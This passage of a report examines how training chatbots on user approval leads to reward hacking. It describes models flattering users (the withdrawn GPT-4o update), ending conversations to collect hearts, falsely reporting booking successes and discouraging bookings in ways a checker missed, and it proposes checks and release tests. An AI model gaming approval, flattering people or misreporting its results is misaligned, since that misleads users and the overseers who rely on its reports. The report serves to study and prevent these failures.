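| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Love reactions are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to only 28 more per 100,000 replies, while the helpfulness score, which came from a separate reward model, fell by 16%. The smaller weight lowered helpfulness by about 4%, but the increase in Love reactions is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%.

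The farewells appeared because users often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. With the larger weight, the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason, using phrases such as "bye, sending love!" Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The reward model predicted approval well. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions among real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Accurate predictions of users' marks are therefore not evidence that the reward model can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

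### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

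OpenAI's fuller account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also writes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem. The account does not compare the model with a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the change that data caused.

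Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. A model trained to win approval will tend to pass a release test that is also based on approval.

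### Giving users something to check

The most direct remedy is to let users check whether the answer is right. The best evidence for this is the 2023 trial, in which the system improved with marks from users who could check its answers. For a long document, the evaluators' results suggest showing the relevant passage instead of the whole text. The software should copy that passage directly from the source, because a model can produce a convincing fake quotation.

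For an action such as a booking, the interface could show the airline's own confirmation. It could also ask for the mark after the customer has had a chance to use the ticket. Kongsilp suggests learning from later events such as returns and cancellations, although these arrive slowly and have their own biases. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that feels good at first and turns out badly, but it wouldn't reveal errors the user never discovers.

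Users can judge some tasks within a product more easily than others. Before any training on τ²-bench, Kongsilp's reader found approval after 50% of the successful retail conversations and only 6% of the failed ones. For airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures. The right response to some airline requests was to refuse, which may have left customers dissatisfied. On these figures, a developer could train on retail customers' reactions but should exclude those of airline customers.

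None of these studies randomly varied whether users saw the evidence. A developer could show it to a random half of users and compare how often each half marks known wrong answers "correct".

### Combining marks with other checks

Developers don't need to rely on user approval when software can check the outcome. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an agent on 97 simulated banking tasks, with four attempts at each. After every attempt, the agent found out whether the final database was right, then wrote a short lesson and stored it for later attempts, without any change to its weights.

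| Feedback after each attempt | Average success rate, Mistral Large |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Right or wrong | 10.3% |
| Right or wrong, plus the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% |

A single accurate bit therefore raised success to 1.6 times its original level. That bit is no more detailed than a thumbs-up, but it comes from the database, which a customer giving a thumbs-up can't see. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. They didn't test inaccurate verdicts, and because they repeated each task, the result applies mainly to situations that recur.

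Developers also need a rule for when a user's mark conflicts with the check. Suppose a false booking confirmation earns 1 from users and 0 from the check, while an honest report of failure earns the reverse. If the training software adds the two rewards, the false confirmation gets the higher total whenever users' marks have the larger weight. A safer rule is to count a "correct" or "partially correct" mark only if the answer passes the check, and to reward answers that fail as if users had marked them "wrong". Users' marks can then distinguish between answers that pass, for example by how clear or complete they are. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for future work, in which the Love reward would count only if the helpfulness score is high.

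The rule depends on an accurate check. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This often reduced the harm, and in the booking task it stopped the assistant from reporting false successes. But the assistant instead learned to discourage people from booking, which the checker often missed. Adding standard safety examples to the therapy training did little to reduce harm, even when they made up 75% of the data.

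Some users may also deliberately approve false or harmful answers, so developers should look for suspicious patterns before training on anyone's marks.

### Withholding judgement on unclear reactions

After polite users caused three runs to collapse, Kongsilp built a stricter reader that first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If it isn't, the model learns nothing from it. On recorded reactions from the earlier runs, the share of polite complaints and abandoned attempts misclassified as approval fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. The improvement may be smaller with other users, because Kongsilp wrote the reader's instructions with those failures in mind and included an almost identical example.

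Four of the five new runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the score of 63 with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single misread reaction on the first night. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although only 2–10% of their training examples were failures. With the stricter reader, they had only about two training examples a day.

The shortage of examples may explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test this. One way to test it would be to limit a run with true outcomes to two examples a day. Until then, developers who discard unclear feedback should keep measuring performance after the first few weeks, even if the remaining examples look clean.

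Buttons make feedback less ambiguous, because a user can thank the assistant and still mark its answer wrong. But polite users may choose "partially correct" for completely wrong answers because it feels gentler, and a reward of 0.5 would then train the model to repeat those answers. Developers could check a sample of answers marked "partially correct" before giving that label a positive reward. Adding a "can't tell" button would not help when users are confident that a wrong answer is correct.

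### Testing before release

General safety tests may not detect a model that has learned to exploit user approval. Williams and colleagues found that their harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users rewarded harmful replies, the scores did not differ at all. Eshuijs and colleagues compared seven safety benchmarks with the harm that appeared after training, and none predicted it consistently across their three settings. One sycophancy benchmark strongly predicted harm for general advice but not for the therapy chatbot.

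The tests therefore need to resemble the product and include the kinds of users whose approval is easiest to win. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and has committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when users seem to like the new version. Meta's experience with its AI characters showed that relying on a reward model trained on user traffic is also risky.

For three-level feedback, the most useful test is probably to check regularly whether answers that users marked "correct" are right. An expert, or software with access to the true outcome, could examine 200 of them from each round. If 10% are wrong, the standard error is about two percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a large increase in later rounds. Developers should also keep a separate set of questions with known answers, as Gao and colleagues did. If users mark more answers "correct" while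 accuracy on those questions stays flat or falls, developers should stop training on the marks until they know why.
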